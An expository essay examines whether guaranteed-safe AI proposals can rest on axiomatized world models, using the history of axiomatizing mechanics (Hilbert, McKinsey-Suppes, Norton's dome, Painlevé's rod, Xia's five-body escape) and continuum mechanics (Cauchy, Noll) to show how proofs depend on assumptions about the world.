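# Can safety in the physical world be axiomatized? The evidence from mechanics and thermodynamics

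## What a proof about the physical world has to assume

To axiomatize a theory is to state a short list of undefined basic notions and assumptions, then derive everything else in the theory from them by logic alone. Euclid attempted this for geometry around 300 BC. Since 1900, physicists and mathematicians have attempted it for mechanics, the science of force and motion, and for thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. Several groups of AI researchers now propose that developers should prove mathematically that an AI system will not do unacceptable damage before anyone switches it on. Such a proof needs a formal theory of whatever the system can affect, including pumps, vehicles, chemicals and people. The attempts to axiomatize mechanics and thermodynamics are evidence of how efforts to write such theories tend to turn out.

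### Axioms, primitives and deduction

The usual model for a modern axiom system is *Foundations of Geometry*, which the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1899. It begins with three sets of objects, called points, lines and planes. These objects and relations such as "lies between" are primitives, which means that the system uses them without defining them. A reader may assume only what the axioms state about them. The axioms come in five groups: incidence (which points lie on which lines and planes), order, congruence, parallels and continuity.

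Two of the order axioms listed in *Hilbert's Axioms for Euclidean Geometry* are enough to prove that any line with two points has a third. The distinctness axiom is that if B lies between A and C, then A, B and C are three different points of a line. The extension axiom is that for any two different points A and C, the line AC contains a point B such that C lies between A and B. If a line has two different points A and C, the extension axiom gives a point B beyond C on that line, and the distinctness axiom makes B different from both. The proof can be followed without a drawing or any idea of what a point is.

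The deduction never uses the meaning of the words, so its conclusion holds for any objects that satisfy the axioms. Hilbert made this point in a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege in December 1899, quoted at length in the historian Leo Corry's *Hilbert's 6th Problem*. He wrote that the statements of the theory of electricity would also hold for any other things that obeyed the same axioms. He added that applying a theory to the world takes a certain amount of good will and tact, as when we treat very small bodies as points and light rays as lines. That step is not part of the deduction, so no theorem of geometry can establish that a light ray behaves like a line.

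Hilbert wanted his axioms to be independent of one another and sufficient to yield the known theorems. Above all he came to want them consistent, meaning that no finite chain of deductions from them ends in a contradiction. For geometry he had a way to show this. Read "point" as a set of coordinates, and every axiom turns into a statement about numbers, so that a contradiction in geometry would show up as a contradiction in arithmetic. (This moves the burden onto arithmetic, as Hilbert knew.)

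Hilbert considered whether the axioms are true of space to be a separate, empirical question. Corry describes the importance Hilbert attached to a measurement by Carl Friedrich Gauss, who summed the angles of a triangle formed by three mountain peaks in Hannover. In Euclidean geometry, those angles must add up to 180 degrees. Hilbert found Gauss's result convincing, but he allowed that a later measurement might disagree, and in that case he expected the axiom of parallels to be the one that changed.

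### Hilbert's sixth problem

In his 1900 Paris lecture, *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert set out problems for the coming century. The sixth was "to treat in the same manner, by means of axioms, those physical sciences" that rely heavily on mathematics, beginning with probability and mechanics. One task he named was to find axioms for probability and a rigorous version of the averaging methods used in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The other was to derive the laws of motion of continuous materials from a description in terms of atoms, by carrying through the limiting processes that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had indicated.

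In 1933, Andrey Kolmogorov settled the mathematics of probability with axioms stating that every event has a probability from 0 to 1, the certain event has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The axioms don't determine which probabilities hold in the world. For example, a fair coin and a loaded one both satisfy them. Getting from atoms to continuous matter took far longer, and a derivation of the equations of fluids from colliding particles appeared only in 2025.

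Hilbert wanted to axiomatize physics partly because he distrusted how physicists worked. When experiments force a physicist to adopt a new hypothesis, he adds it to the old ones and relies on experiment and intuition to believe that they are all consistent. Hilbert thought this was unacceptable in a rigorous theory, and he told Frege that physicists "often allow sheer nonsense to appear in their investigations".

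Unlike most of Hilbert's other problems, the sixth is what Corry calls a general task, for which Hilbert set no clear criteria of completion. Corry also stresses that Hilbert meant axiomatization as a tool for examining theories that were already well established. Hilbert told his students in 1905 that science first secures comfortable rooms to wander around in, and shores up the foundations when they begin to give. A safety guarantee for an AI system reverses that order, because it has to be in place before the system runs, and many of the settings where people want to use AI have no settled theory to axiomatize.

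### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the common form of the proposals for AI. A guaranteed safe system comes with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and it must predict what would happen after a given output. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where a full proof is out of reach, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation is also enough.

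Dalrymple and colleagues argue for this approach by pointing to the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. The estimate no longer holds if human drivers learn to take advantage of the car's caution. A proof can in principle cover untested situations, but only those included in the world model. They therefore want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact. They also grade world models by how strong an assurance each kind could support.

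Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim about what such models can cover, writing in *Provably safe systems* that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They envisage drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories that will not operate without a proof of safety, and argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Later, in a list of research challenges, they make the weaker claim that any physical system can be *approximated* as a computation, and they call bounding the error a key challenge. The weaker claim is defensible for a good deal of engineering, but any proof of safety then depends on the error bounds. For social systems, the paper suggests game theory and the design of incentives, which is a research direction and not yet a precise model.

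### A valid proof and an overheated tank

Software engineers ran into the gap between proof and world well before anyone proposed guarantees for AI. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a framework for requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing what a computer system is supposed to achieve, which Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, later condensed. It separates three kinds of statement, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, gives Zave and Jackson's definitions. A requirement R describes the surroundings as the customer would like them to be because of the machine. A domain assumption W describes them as they are whatever the machine does. A specification S describes behaviour that a programmer can implement directly. The engineer's job is to show that

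W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, where others write W. He insists that the deduction may draw on no further knowledge of the environment, so whatever the proof needs to know about the world, somebody has to put into W.

Take a tank of water with an electric heater, and let R be that the water stays below 90 °C. The controller has no direct access to the water. It receives a reading from a sensor, and it can open a relay. S might then be: open the relay the moment the reading reaches 85 °C, and keep it open. W has to connect the reading and the relay to the water. Suppose it contains these assumptions:

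- The water starts cold, and nothing but the heater warms it.
- The sensor reads within 2 °C of the water's true temperature.
- Opening the relay cuts the current at once, after which the hot element warms the water by at most another 2 °C.

The proof adds two upper bounds. When the reading reaches 85 °C, the water is at 87 °C or less, and the element heats it by at most 2 °C more, so the temperature peaks no higher than 89 °C.

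If limescale builds up on the sensor until it reads 6 °C low, the controller opens the relay at a reading of 85 °C, as S specifies, but the water is already at 91 °C and R has failed. The program has no bug and the proof has no gap, because the proof established only that R holds wherever W and S do. Relay contacts that weld shut, or a solar panel later plumbed into the tank, would violate other assumptions with the same result. In general, a cut-off at *c* degrees, with sensor error up to *e* and residual heating up to *r*, is safe if *c* + *e* + *r* < 90. An engineer who distrusts the sensor can lower *c*, but she still has to assume a value for *e*.

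Jackson cites an accident of this type at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve. In the terms of the schema, the design relied on the false assumption that the state of the current revealed the state of the valve.

Jackson adds that W must describe the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running, and that some of the changes the machine causes, such as those in traffic patterns or human habits, are very hard to predict. AI makes prediction harder because, as Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note, powerful systems are likely to create unprecedented situations.

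The schema applies almost unchanged to guaranteed safe AI, but the terminology can be confusing because the "safety specification" corresponds to R, the requirement, not to S.

| Requirements engineering | Guaranteed safe AI | The tank |
|---|---|---|
| W, domain assumptions | World model | Sensor error, residual heat, no other heat source |
| S, specification of the machine | Behaviour of the AI system | Open the relay at a reading of 85 °C |
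| R, requirement | Safety specification | Water stays below 90 °C |
| Deduction of R from W and S | Task of the verifier | 85 + 2 + 2 = 89 |

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to write an adequate world model W. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is right, and making them explicit is useful, since an inspector can check the sensor for limescale only if she knows that the proof depends on it. But it does not make the beliefs any truer. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a planner needs only one route that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every route that ends badly. A model good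 enough for planning may therefore be far too inaccurate for verification.

### Three questions for any set of axioms

Hilbert's demands and what happened to the tank lead to three questions about any formal theory of part of the physical world. Are its axioms consistent? Do they determine what happens? Are they true of the actual system, within a known error? The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

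A proof of safety is worthless if its assumptions are inconsistent, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose one engineer writes into W that the sensor is exact, and a colleague writes that it always reads at least 1 °C low. The safety requirement then follows for any controller, including one that never opens the relay. Someone would notice this in a tank model. But in a world model that many people or programs assemble from separately written parts, an automatic proof search could find the contradiction before anyone noticed it, and return a formally valid proof that gives no evidence of safety.

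Axioms may also be consistent but too weak to prove or disprove a safety property. Without the assumption about residual heat, the axioms imply neither R nor its failure, and the water might peak at 87 °C or at 97 °C. Tegmark and Omohundro do not address this possibility when they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This holds for a computer with a finite number of states and a full description. For a physical system, the missing proof shows only that the axioms permit a violation, which may be impossible in the real world. Weak axioms are still enough to prove safety if every future they permit is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, with a model that allows a whole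 range of conduct and a verifier that has to establish safety for all of it.

The remaining question is truth, and the answer is a matter of degree. Jackson observes that a claim about a system can be no more accurate than the fit between the formal description and the informal reality. In a simple calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a proof of safety over *n* steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)^*n* in the real world. If a controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the formula supports about 92% confidence for a day of operation and less than 8% for a month. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can be wrong in ways that hurt nobody. The calculation also requires a value for ε, which no deduction inside the model can supply. An engineer can measure the corresponding figure for a temperature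 sensor in an afternoon with a good thermometer. It is much less clear what one would measure for a model of how people will respond to a new AI system.

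## Laws of motion for particles and rigid bodies

Newton's laws of motion are not yet axioms in Hilbert's sense, although mechanics should be an easy case. Isaac Newton set it out in 1687 as a list of definitions and laws, engineers have relied on it ever since, and it describes the motion of a robot arm or a delivery drone very closely. By the first law, an undisturbed body moves in a straight line at constant speed, but whether a path is straight depends on the observer. A ball that rolls straight across the ground follows a curve as seen from a merry-go-round. Ludwig Lange addressed this problem in 1885 by introducing the inertial frame, a standpoint from which undisturbed bodies move as the first law requires. The concept of force caused even more trouble, and physicists still argue about it. *A Huygens-Leibniz-Lange framework for classical mechanics* (2026) rebuilds the laws from distances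 and time intervals that an observer can measure directly.

### Hertz and Hamel

Heinrich Hertz's *Principles of Mechanics* (1894) has only space, time and mass as basic notions, and leaves out force. Its single law is that an isolated system moves at constant speed along the straightest path that the connections between its parts allow. Where other physicists would speak of a force on a body, Hertz supposed that the body is connected to further masses that nobody can see. Corry counts Hertz's ideas among the most important influences from physics on Hilbert's view of axioms. But the scheme was incomplete as a working theory, because Hertz could not say which hidden masses would produce gravity. In *Über die Grundlagen der Mechanik* (1908), Georg Hamel, a former doctoral student of Hilbert's, made force a basic notion again and applied his axioms to small volumes of matter instead of points.

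### A system of particles in seven conditions

In the early 1950s J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, philosophers at Stanford, wanted an axiom system for mechanics that would satisfy a logician. They worked it out with Alvin Sugar, and the three published it in 1953 as *Axiomatic Foundations of Classical Particle Mechanics*. McKinsey and Suppes (1953), in *Philosophy and the Axiomatic Foundations of Physics*, restate the system for three-dimensional space and explain the method. To axiomatize a theory, in their sense, is to define a predicate, here "is a system of classical particle mechanics", with nothing but logic and set theory. Everyday words such as "observation" and "information" may not occur in the definition. (They fault the physicist Homi Bhabha for a postulate about the information that observation can yield.)

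A system consists of two sets, P and T, and three functions, m, s and f. It is a system of classical particle mechanics if it meets these conditions:

- P, the set of particles, is finite and has at least one member.
- T, the set of times, is an interval of real numbers.
- The function m assigns to each particle a positive real number, its mass.
- The function s assigns to each particle at each time a three-dimensional vector, its position.
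- The function f assigns a three-dimensional vector to each particle *p*, time *t* and positive whole number *i*. This vector is the *i*-th force on *p* at time *t*.
- For each particle and time, the forces have a finite sum that does not depend on the order of adding them (the series converges absolutely).
- For each particle and time, the position has a second derivative s″, the acceleration, and it satisfies the equation

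m(*p*) s″(*p*, *t*) = f(*p*, *t*, 1) + f(*p*, *t*, 2) + f(*p*, *t*, 3) + …

One example is a 2 kg stone that falls for one second from a height of 5 metres. P contains the stone, T runs from 0 to 1, the mass is 2 and the height at time *t* is 5 − 4.9*t*². The first force is the stone's weight, −19.6 newtons, and all the others are zero. The acceleration is −9.8, and 2 × (−9.8) = −19.6, so the equation holds.

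Newton's second law, by which mass times acceleration equals total force, is the only condition that looks like physics. The others specify what kind of mathematical object each letter stands for, which physicists usually leave to the reader. McKinsey and Suppes explain words like "particle" and "mass" separately, as part of the intended interpretation. A particle may be a small body or the centre of mass of a large one, and the numbering of the forces has no physical meaning. They also admit that some of the precision is just for convenience. No measurement could distinguish an interval of real numbers from the set of fractions in it, but calculus is awkward without the full interval.

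Consistency is the first thing to check in any world model. These axioms are consistent, at least if set theory is, because a single particle that stays at rest with no force on it satisfies all of them.

### What follows from the axioms

Newton's first law is missing from the list because it follows from the seven conditions. If the forces on a particle add up to zero, its acceleration is zero, so it stays at rest or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Newton's third law, by which two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other, is also missing. Authors disagree about how to treat it, so McKinsey, Sugar and Suppes asked how much would depend on including it. They proved that every system satisfying the seven conditions is part of a larger system that also satisfies the third law. The extra particles, which need not exist, take up the reaction forces, much as Hertz's hidden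 masses took the place of forces.

In *Transformations of Systems of Classical Particle Mechanics*, McKinsey and Suppes then worked out which changes of coordinates and units always turn one system of particle mechanics into another. Apart from changes of unit, these are rotations, reflections, shifts of the origin in space or time, reversal of time, and the addition of a constant velocity. Physicists already believed that such changes leave Newton's mechanics intact (the same laws of motion hold on a steadily moving train, for example), so the result supports the axioms.

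Axiomatizing mechanics also showed that some common phrases cannot be used in a formal proof as they stand. One is the textbook statement that a body's centre of mass moves *as if* all the mass were concentrated there, because logicians have never agreed on the rules for counterfactual reasoning. McKinsey and Suppes replace the phrase with a relation between the original system and one with a single heavy particle, both of which satisfy the axioms. A safety claim needs the same treatment if it concerns what would happen after an output that an AI system has not yet given.

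Suppes later urged philosophers of science to axiomatize every developed branch of empirical science. The group had made a good start with mechanics, but the journal's editor was unhappy with the 1953 paper.

### Truesdell's objection

Clifford Truesdell criticized the axioms for particle mechanics. Ball and James (2002), in *The Scientific Life and Influence of Clifford Ambrose Truesdell III*, describe him as pre-eminent in the development of continuum mechanics, the theory of materials that fill space without gaps, in the decades after the Second World War. Suppes (1974), in *The Axiomatic Method in the Empirical Sciences*, recalls Truesdell's view that treating forces as triples of real numbers that add in the obvious way gives no deep insight into what forces are. Suppes agreed, but did not think this made the axioms wrong. The first task had been to find axioms that cover what physicists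 ordinarily call particle mechanics and leave no mathematical assumption unstated.

The axioms allow a particle to follow any path that has an acceleration at every moment. If the first force is defined as the mass times the acceleration, and all the other forces are set to zero, all seven conditions hold. A brick that rises from a table, hovers for a minute and settles gently against the ceiling is therefore a system of classical particle mechanics. McKinsey and Suppes use the same construction in one of their proofs, where they take an arbitrary smooth curve, give the particle a mass of 1 and define the force as the acceleration.

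This is a serious weakness for safety, and a more basic one than Suppes's reply suggests, because axioms that permit practically every smooth motion cannot support a proof that a particular motion will not happen. The third law does not help much, since one can always satisfy it by inventing particles. The axioms do not fully fix even the geometry. McKinsey and Suppes point out that the axioms still hold if one measures in feet along one axis and in yards along another, as long as one distorts the forces in the same way. This freedom disappears in what they call ultra-classical systems, where the force between two particles acts along the line joining them and depends on their distance apart. The axioms therefore begin to exclude possibilities once someone supplies a law of force.

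Later axiom systems have the same gap. Sant'Anna and Maia (2000), in *Axioms for Mach's mechanics*, axiomatize mechanics in the spirit of the physicist Ernst Mach and count it as a merit that their axioms are consistent with any force that obeys the third law. By contrast, axioms can completely specify the space and time in which Newtonian bodies move. Ketland (2023) gives such axioms and proves that all their full models have the same structure. Wilczek (2005), in *Comments on the Culture of the Force*, sees significant problems in taking F = ma as a primary principle and suggests that momentum and energy might be better starting points.

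Suppes wanted something closer to Hilbert's geometry, with force analysed in simple terms. He thought the psychologist David Krantz had come nearer to it, with axioms for forces in balance. In a typical example, a ring sits around a post at the centre of a table, and strings run from the ring over pulleys at the edge to hanging weights. The basic notions are arrangements of weights, combining two arrangements, multiplying all the weights by a number, and the set of arrangements that leave the ring at rest. These axioms work mainly for forces that produce no motion. Walter Noll's axioms for continuous bodies go further, but they require advanced mathematics from the start. In 1974 Suppes still listed an elementary axiomatization of force as an open problem.

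The 1953 axioms imply a kind of determinism. If two systems have the same particles, masses and forces, and the particles start with the same positions and velocities, then they move identically at all times, because the accelerations are known and integrating them twice gives the positions. But the function f takes a time as its input, so to use this result one must already know which force will act at each future moment. Physicists normally know how the force depends on the particles' positions instead. The future force then depends on the future positions they want to predict, and it is no longer obvious that the problem has exactly one solution.

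### Norton's dome

The philosopher John Norton found a strikingly simple case with more than one. In *The Dome* by Norton (2008), a point of unit mass sits at rest on the very top of a dome and can slide over it without friction. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by

h = (2/3g) r^(3/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It is a shallow dome, which one metre from the top has dropped only 7 centimetres or so. The force along the surface is g times the slope, and the slope is √r / g, so the force is √r. For a unit mass the second law becomes

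r″ = √r

One solution is r = 0 at all times. The mass stays on top, where the force is zero and so is the acceleration. But now choose any moment T, and let the mass stay on top until T and then slide away so that

r = (t − T)⁴/144

The first derivative is (t − T)³/36 and the second is (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of (t − T)⁴/144, so this motion also obeys the second law. The mass has moved 7 millimetres one second after T, and a metre after about three and a half seconds. It can start moving at any time and in any direction, and Newton's laws give no probabilities for the time or the direction.

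Norton argues that Newton's laws do not require anything to set the mass going. At the moment T there is no net force and no acceleration, as the first law requires. T is the *last* moment at which the mass is not accelerating, and there is no first moment at which it is, so there is no instant at which a cause could act. The motion seems less strange in reverse. If someone slides the mass up the dome at exactly the right speed, it reaches the top after a finite time and stops there, and Newton's laws allow the reverse of any motion on this dome. On an ordinary rounded hill, the force near the top is proportional to r, so the same climb would take for ever.

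The Lipschitz condition excludes such cases. It requires that the forces at two nearby points never differ by more than some fixed multiple of the distance between the points. Where it holds, the starting position and velocity determine the motion. The force √r violates it at the top of the dome. Between the top and a point at distance r, the force changes by √r, which is 1/√r times the distance. That multiple is already 100 at a tenth of a millimetre (r = 0.0001), and it grows without limit closer in. The violation comes from the dome's shape, as the blog Wooster Physicists explains. The surface and its slope are continuous, but the slope's rate of change is not. Norton began with a textbook violation of the condition and worked backwards to a surface that would produce it. A force of the same form could also arise without a dome, since a sphere of electric charge with a density proportional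 to 1/√r would push a test charge outwards in this way.

### Replies to the dome

Alexandre Korolev has suggested that Newtonian physics tacitly assumes the Lipschitz condition, which the dome violates. Norton answers that this requirement may be too strong, because the condition is sufficient for a unique motion but not necessary. For example, the equation r″ = √r has exactly one solution if the motion starts from r = 0 with a small outward velocity instead of at rest, although the condition still fails there. (David Malament showed that a mass moving this way on the dome would fly off the surface, so the example applies only to the equation.) Simply stipulating that the theory is deterministic does not help either, because that gives no way to choose which of the competing motions to keep.

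Others call the dome unphysical. Norton agrees that nobody could build one. Under quantum mechanics, a mass can't be placed exactly at a point and exactly at rest, and Korolev observed that any elastic give in the surface would destroy the shape at the top. But the dome is meant to test Newtonian mechanics, and Norton argues that its idealizations are no stranger than those in any mechanics textbook, where masses are points and tables have perfectly sharp edges. I think many readers will feel that the best reply to him concerns limits.

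A mass at rest on top of a dome stays there forever if the curvature at the top is finite, however large. The indeterminism appears only when the curvature is infinite. Norton accepts this but denies that it puts the dome outside Newtonian mechanics. Similarly, the internal forces in a loaded beam resting on supports have definite values if the beam is even slightly elastic, but are indeterminate if it is perfectly rigid. Yet nobody concludes that rigid beams lie outside Newtonian mechanics.

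Norton is right that the three laws permit the motion. For a safety proof, however, his dome adds little to the much more familiar problem that tiny differences in starting position can grow large. On a rounded dome where r″ = r, a mass that starts one nanometre from the top is a metre away after about 21 seconds. No sensor can establish that a mass is closer to the top than that, so a proof has to cover every starting point within the sensor's error. It must then allow for the mass staying put for a long time or sliding off in any direction, as it must on Norton's dome.

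### Painlevé's rod

Rigid bodies with friction pose a worse problem, which the mathematician Paul Painlevé described in 1895. A uniform rigid rod of mass m and length 2l slides with its lower end on a rough table, at an angle θ to the horizontal. The lower end leads and the rest of the rod leans back behind it, like a stick of chalk pushed tip first across a board.

The table pushes the rod up with a force N. By Coulomb's law of friction, it also resists the sliding with a force μN, where the coefficient μ measures the roughness. If the rod turns at a rate ω, Newton's laws give the upward acceleration *a* of its lower end as

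a = lω² sin θ − g + (N/m)(1 + 3 cos² θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ)

In the last bracket, the 1 accounts for the push N lifting the rod as a whole, and the next term accounts for N turning the rod so that its lower end rises. The friction term has a minus sign because friction turns the rod the other way, driving that end down into the table. Rigid contact adds three conditions. N is never negative, because the table cannot pull. While the end touches the table, *a* is never negative, because the end cannot sink into it. If the end lifts off, N is zero.

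The effect is strongest at an angle of about 63°, where tan θ = 2 and the bracket equals 1.6 − 1.2μ. If the rod is not turning when it is at this angle, N must be mg/(1.6 − 1.2μ) to keep the end on the table.

| Coefficient of friction μ | Upward force N needed for contact |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the rod's weight |
| 1.0 | 2.5 times the weight |
| 1.3 | 25 times the weight |
| 1.5 | none works |

At μ = 1.5 the equation is a = −g − 0.2N/m. The end accelerates down into the table whatever upward force N the table exerts, and a larger N increases that downward acceleration, so no acceleration satisfies all the laws at once. If instead the rod turns fast enough that lω² sin θ = 1.5g, the equation becomes a = 0.5g − 0.2N/m, and two outcomes satisfy the laws. Either the end lifts off with N = 0, or it keeps sliding with N equal to 2.5 times the weight.

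For a uniform rod, Painlevé's problem starts at μ = 4/3, which is high for metal on metal but possible for rubber. In 1905 Léon Lecornu proposed letting the velocity jump as though the table had struck the rod, even though nothing has collided. David Stewart proved in 1998 that the problem has solutions if one allows such jumps. The alternative is to give up perfect rigidity. If the rod or the table yields slightly, N depends on how far it has yielded, and the force in the second law is definite at every moment.

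This matters more for AI guarantees than the dome does, because engineers routinely model robots as rigid parts with friction. If the laws allow no motion from a state, any safety claim about what happens next follows automatically, as it did from the contradictory sensor assumptions in the tank model. Somebody therefore has to prove separately that each state has a continuation.

### Five bodies that escape to infinity

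Painlevé also asked whether bodies that attract one another by gravity could reach a point where their motion breaks down without a collision. He proved that three bodies cannot, and conjectured that larger numbers can. Zhihong Xia proved this for five bodies in 1992. In his construction, two pairs of equal masses orbit in parallel planes, and a light fifth body moves back and forth along the line through the pairs' centres. It passes each pair when the two masses are close together. Each pass leaves them in a tighter orbit, which releases gravitational energy, and the pair recoils outwards. The fifth body has farther to travel each time, but it speeds up so much that it makes infinitely many trips in a finite time. By then the pairs have receded to infinity in opposite directions.

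The Lipschitz condition does not rule this out. Gravity satisfies it as long as the bodies stay apart, so the motion is unique while it lasts, but the solution ends after a finite time. In the time-reversed solution, five bodies rush in from infinity to a region that was empty, and nothing in its earlier state indicates that they will arrive. Norton mentions related "space invader" systems, which John Mather and Richard McGehee had discovered before Xia. Conservation of energy does not prevent any of this, because point masses can always move closer together and release more energy. Real stars would collide before getting close enough, and no real body can travel faster than light.

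### Wilson's patchwork

The philosopher Mark Wilson argues in *Determinism and the Mystery of the Missing Physics* (2007) and later work that such cases keep turning up because classical mechanics is a patchwork of treatments, some for point masses, some for rigid bodies and some for continuous materials, rather than a single theory with one kind of basic object. When one treatment fails, he says, physicists move to another, often without remarking on it. On his view, a failure of determinism usually means that the description has left out some physics.

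Collisions illustrate the pattern. When two point masses fall straight towards each other, the gravitational force between them grows without limit, so physicists replace them with hard balls and a rule for how they rebound. The rule works well for two balls, but not when a ball moving at speed 1 strikes two others of equal mass that are at rest and touching. Momentum and energy are conserved if the far ball leaves at speed 1 and the other two stop, but also if the first ball bounces back at speed 1/3 and the other two move off together at 2/3. To find out which happens, one has to follow the waves of compression through the balls, which means no longer treating them as rigid.

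The dome, the rod and the five bodies all fit this account, since the problem in each case disappears once the surface can yield, the rod can bend or the stars have some size. Norton's position is also closer to Wilson's than it looks. He concedes that neither an experiment nor a proof can settle what Newtonian theory is, and relies instead on what the community of physicists has taken it to be. But that community has always switched to a different description when the one in use failed, and there is as much reason to count this practice as part of the theory as there is to count the three laws.

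The choice between descriptions of a body is hard to formalize. Truesdell, in *An Idiot's Fugitive Essays on Science*, quotes the mathematician William Feller on how people make it. Rubber is the standard example of a material that is not rigid, yet most textbooks on the motion of cars treat the wheels, including the tyres, as rigid. The sun is treated as a ball of continuous matter in one problem and as a single point in another. Feller concludes that the choice "is not a matter of logic" and changes with experience. A verifier works by logic alone, so somebody has to write into the world model when each description applies, and then prove that the system stays within those limits or that the model switches correctly when it leaves them.

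In a result from Stanford, Ernest Adams, a student of McKinsey and Suppes, proved that every system of rigid-body mechanics has a matching system of particles whose distances from one another never change. The particles keep their distances by definition, and the forces on them are whatever that requires, which is the same freedom that troubled Truesdell. The proof supplies no law of force that would hold a real rod together. This limits its support for the view, contrary to Wilson's, that rigid bodies are nothing over and above particles and that particle mechanics is the one basic theory. When a real rod digs into a table it bends, and how far it bends depends on its stiffness, which engineers measure by loading a sample of the material and seeing how much it gives.

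## Material laws and the mechanics of continua

A square bar of structural steel, 10 mm thick and 2 metres long, stretches by 1 mm when it hangs from a ceiling with a load of 10 kilonewtons, about the weight of a small car, on its lower end. An aluminium bar of the same size stretches by nearly 3 mm under the same load. The metals differ in stiffness, which must be measured. Newton's laws do not explain the difference, since both bars hang at rest and every cross-section of either one carries the same 10 kilonewtons.

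### Balance laws and constitutive laws

Continuum mechanics separates these two kinds of knowledge. Its balance laws hold for every material. Mass is conserved. The momentum of any portion of matter changes at a rate equal to the total force on it, which is Newton's second law. Its energy changes by the work that forces do on it and the heat it receives. *A few remarks on thermomechanics* (Le Dret and Raoult, 2022) points out that equations that apply to all materials cannot be complete.

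Describing a material at one point takes fifteen numbers: one for density, three for velocity, six for the internal forces, three for the flow of heat, and one each for energy and temperature. The balance laws supply five equations, one for mass, three for momentum and one for energy. The other ten equations have to come from constitutive laws, which describe how a particular material responds.

For the hanging bar the constitutive law is Hooke's law,

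σ = Eε

Here σ is the stress, the force divided by the area of the cross-section, and ε is the strain, the stretch divided by the length. The constant E is about 200,000 megapascals (MPa) for steel and 70,000 for aluminium. One megapascal is one newton per square millimetre, so 10,000 newtons on 100 mm² produce a stress of 100 MPa. The strain in steel is then 100/200,000 = 0.0005, so a 2-metre bar stretches by 1 mm.

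No axiom yields the figure of 200,000. Frewer (2008), in *More clarity on the concept of material frame-indifference in classical continuum mechanics*, describes constitutive laws as definitions of ideal materials, which resemble real ones reasonably well over a definite range of forces. That range is part of a law's domain of validity, the conditions under which the law is known to hold to a stated accuracy.

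### Cauchy's stress theorem

The material on one side of an imagined cut through the bar pulls on the other side with a force per unit area called the traction. The traction depends on the direction of the cut, and there are infinitely many directions, so six numbers may seem too few to describe the internal forces. On a cut straight across the bar, the traction is 100 MPa and perpendicular to the cut. On a cut at 45 degrees, the same force is spread over a larger area, so the traction is only 71 MPa. It also acts at an angle to the cut, with 50 MPa pulling the two sides apart and 50 MPa tending to slide them past each other.

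Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved in the 1820s that the tractions on three perpendicular planes determine the tractions on all other planes. Azadi (2017) sets out the proof in detail in *Cauchy Tetrahedron Argument and the Proofs of the Existence of Stress Tensor*. The proof uses a small tetrahedron inside the material, with three faces perpendicular to the x, y and z axes and a slanted fourth face of area A. If the unit vector perpendicular to the slanted face has components n_x, n_y and n_z, the other faces have areas n_x A, n_y A and n_z A. The volume is hA/3, where h is the tetrahedron's height measured from the slanted face.

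By the balance of momentum, the forces on the four faces plus the weight equal the mass times the acceleration. Divide everything by A and let the tetrahedron shrink. The weight and the mass are proportional to the volume, so after the division their terms are proportional to h and vanish. The tractions do not vanish, so they have to balance among themselves:

t = n_x t_x + n_y t_y + n_z t_z

where t is the traction on the slanted plane and t_x is the traction on a plane perpendicular to the x axis. The components of the three vectors on the right form a table of nine numbers, the stress tensor. The balance of angular momentum makes the table symmetric, which leaves six independent numbers.

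Azadi argues that the usual proof has conceptual gaps. For instance, the slanted face never passes through the corner where the other three faces meet, so the proof compares tractions at different points. This gap closes if the traction varies continuously, because the distance between the points shrinks to zero with h. The continuity assumption is a more serious limitation, and Falach (2013), in *Application of Geometric Measure Theory in Continuum Mechanics*, notes that the traditional proof relies on such regularity. The assumption fails at the tip of an ideally sharp crack, where Hooke's law gives an infinite stress, and engineers have to examine crack tips to determine whether a part will break.

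### Noll's axioms

Walter Noll, a former student of Truesdell's, axiomatized this theory in 1959. In Falach's summary, a body is a smooth three-dimensional object with a mass and a piecewise smooth boundary, and a configuration places it in space. A system of forces assigns a force to every part of the body, and the forces on separate parts add up. From this and the balance of momentum, Noll proved Cauchy's assumption that the traction at a point on a surface depends on the surface's direction there and not, say, on its curvature.

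A formal theory of mechanics has to define which pieces of a body count as parts, even though nobody needs such a definition to build a bridge. This proved surprisingly hard. If a block has a wavy side, with infinitely many waves that get smaller and smaller towards a corner, its overlap with a straight-sided block can consist of infinitely many separate slivers. The boundary of that overlap is no longer piecewise smooth, so the axioms can fail to assign a force to the overlap of two legitimate parts. Noll later required that overlaps and unions of parts always be parts themselves, and in 1988 he and Epifanio Virga proposed a class of regions that meets this requirement. Falach extends the theory to bodies with fractal boundaries.

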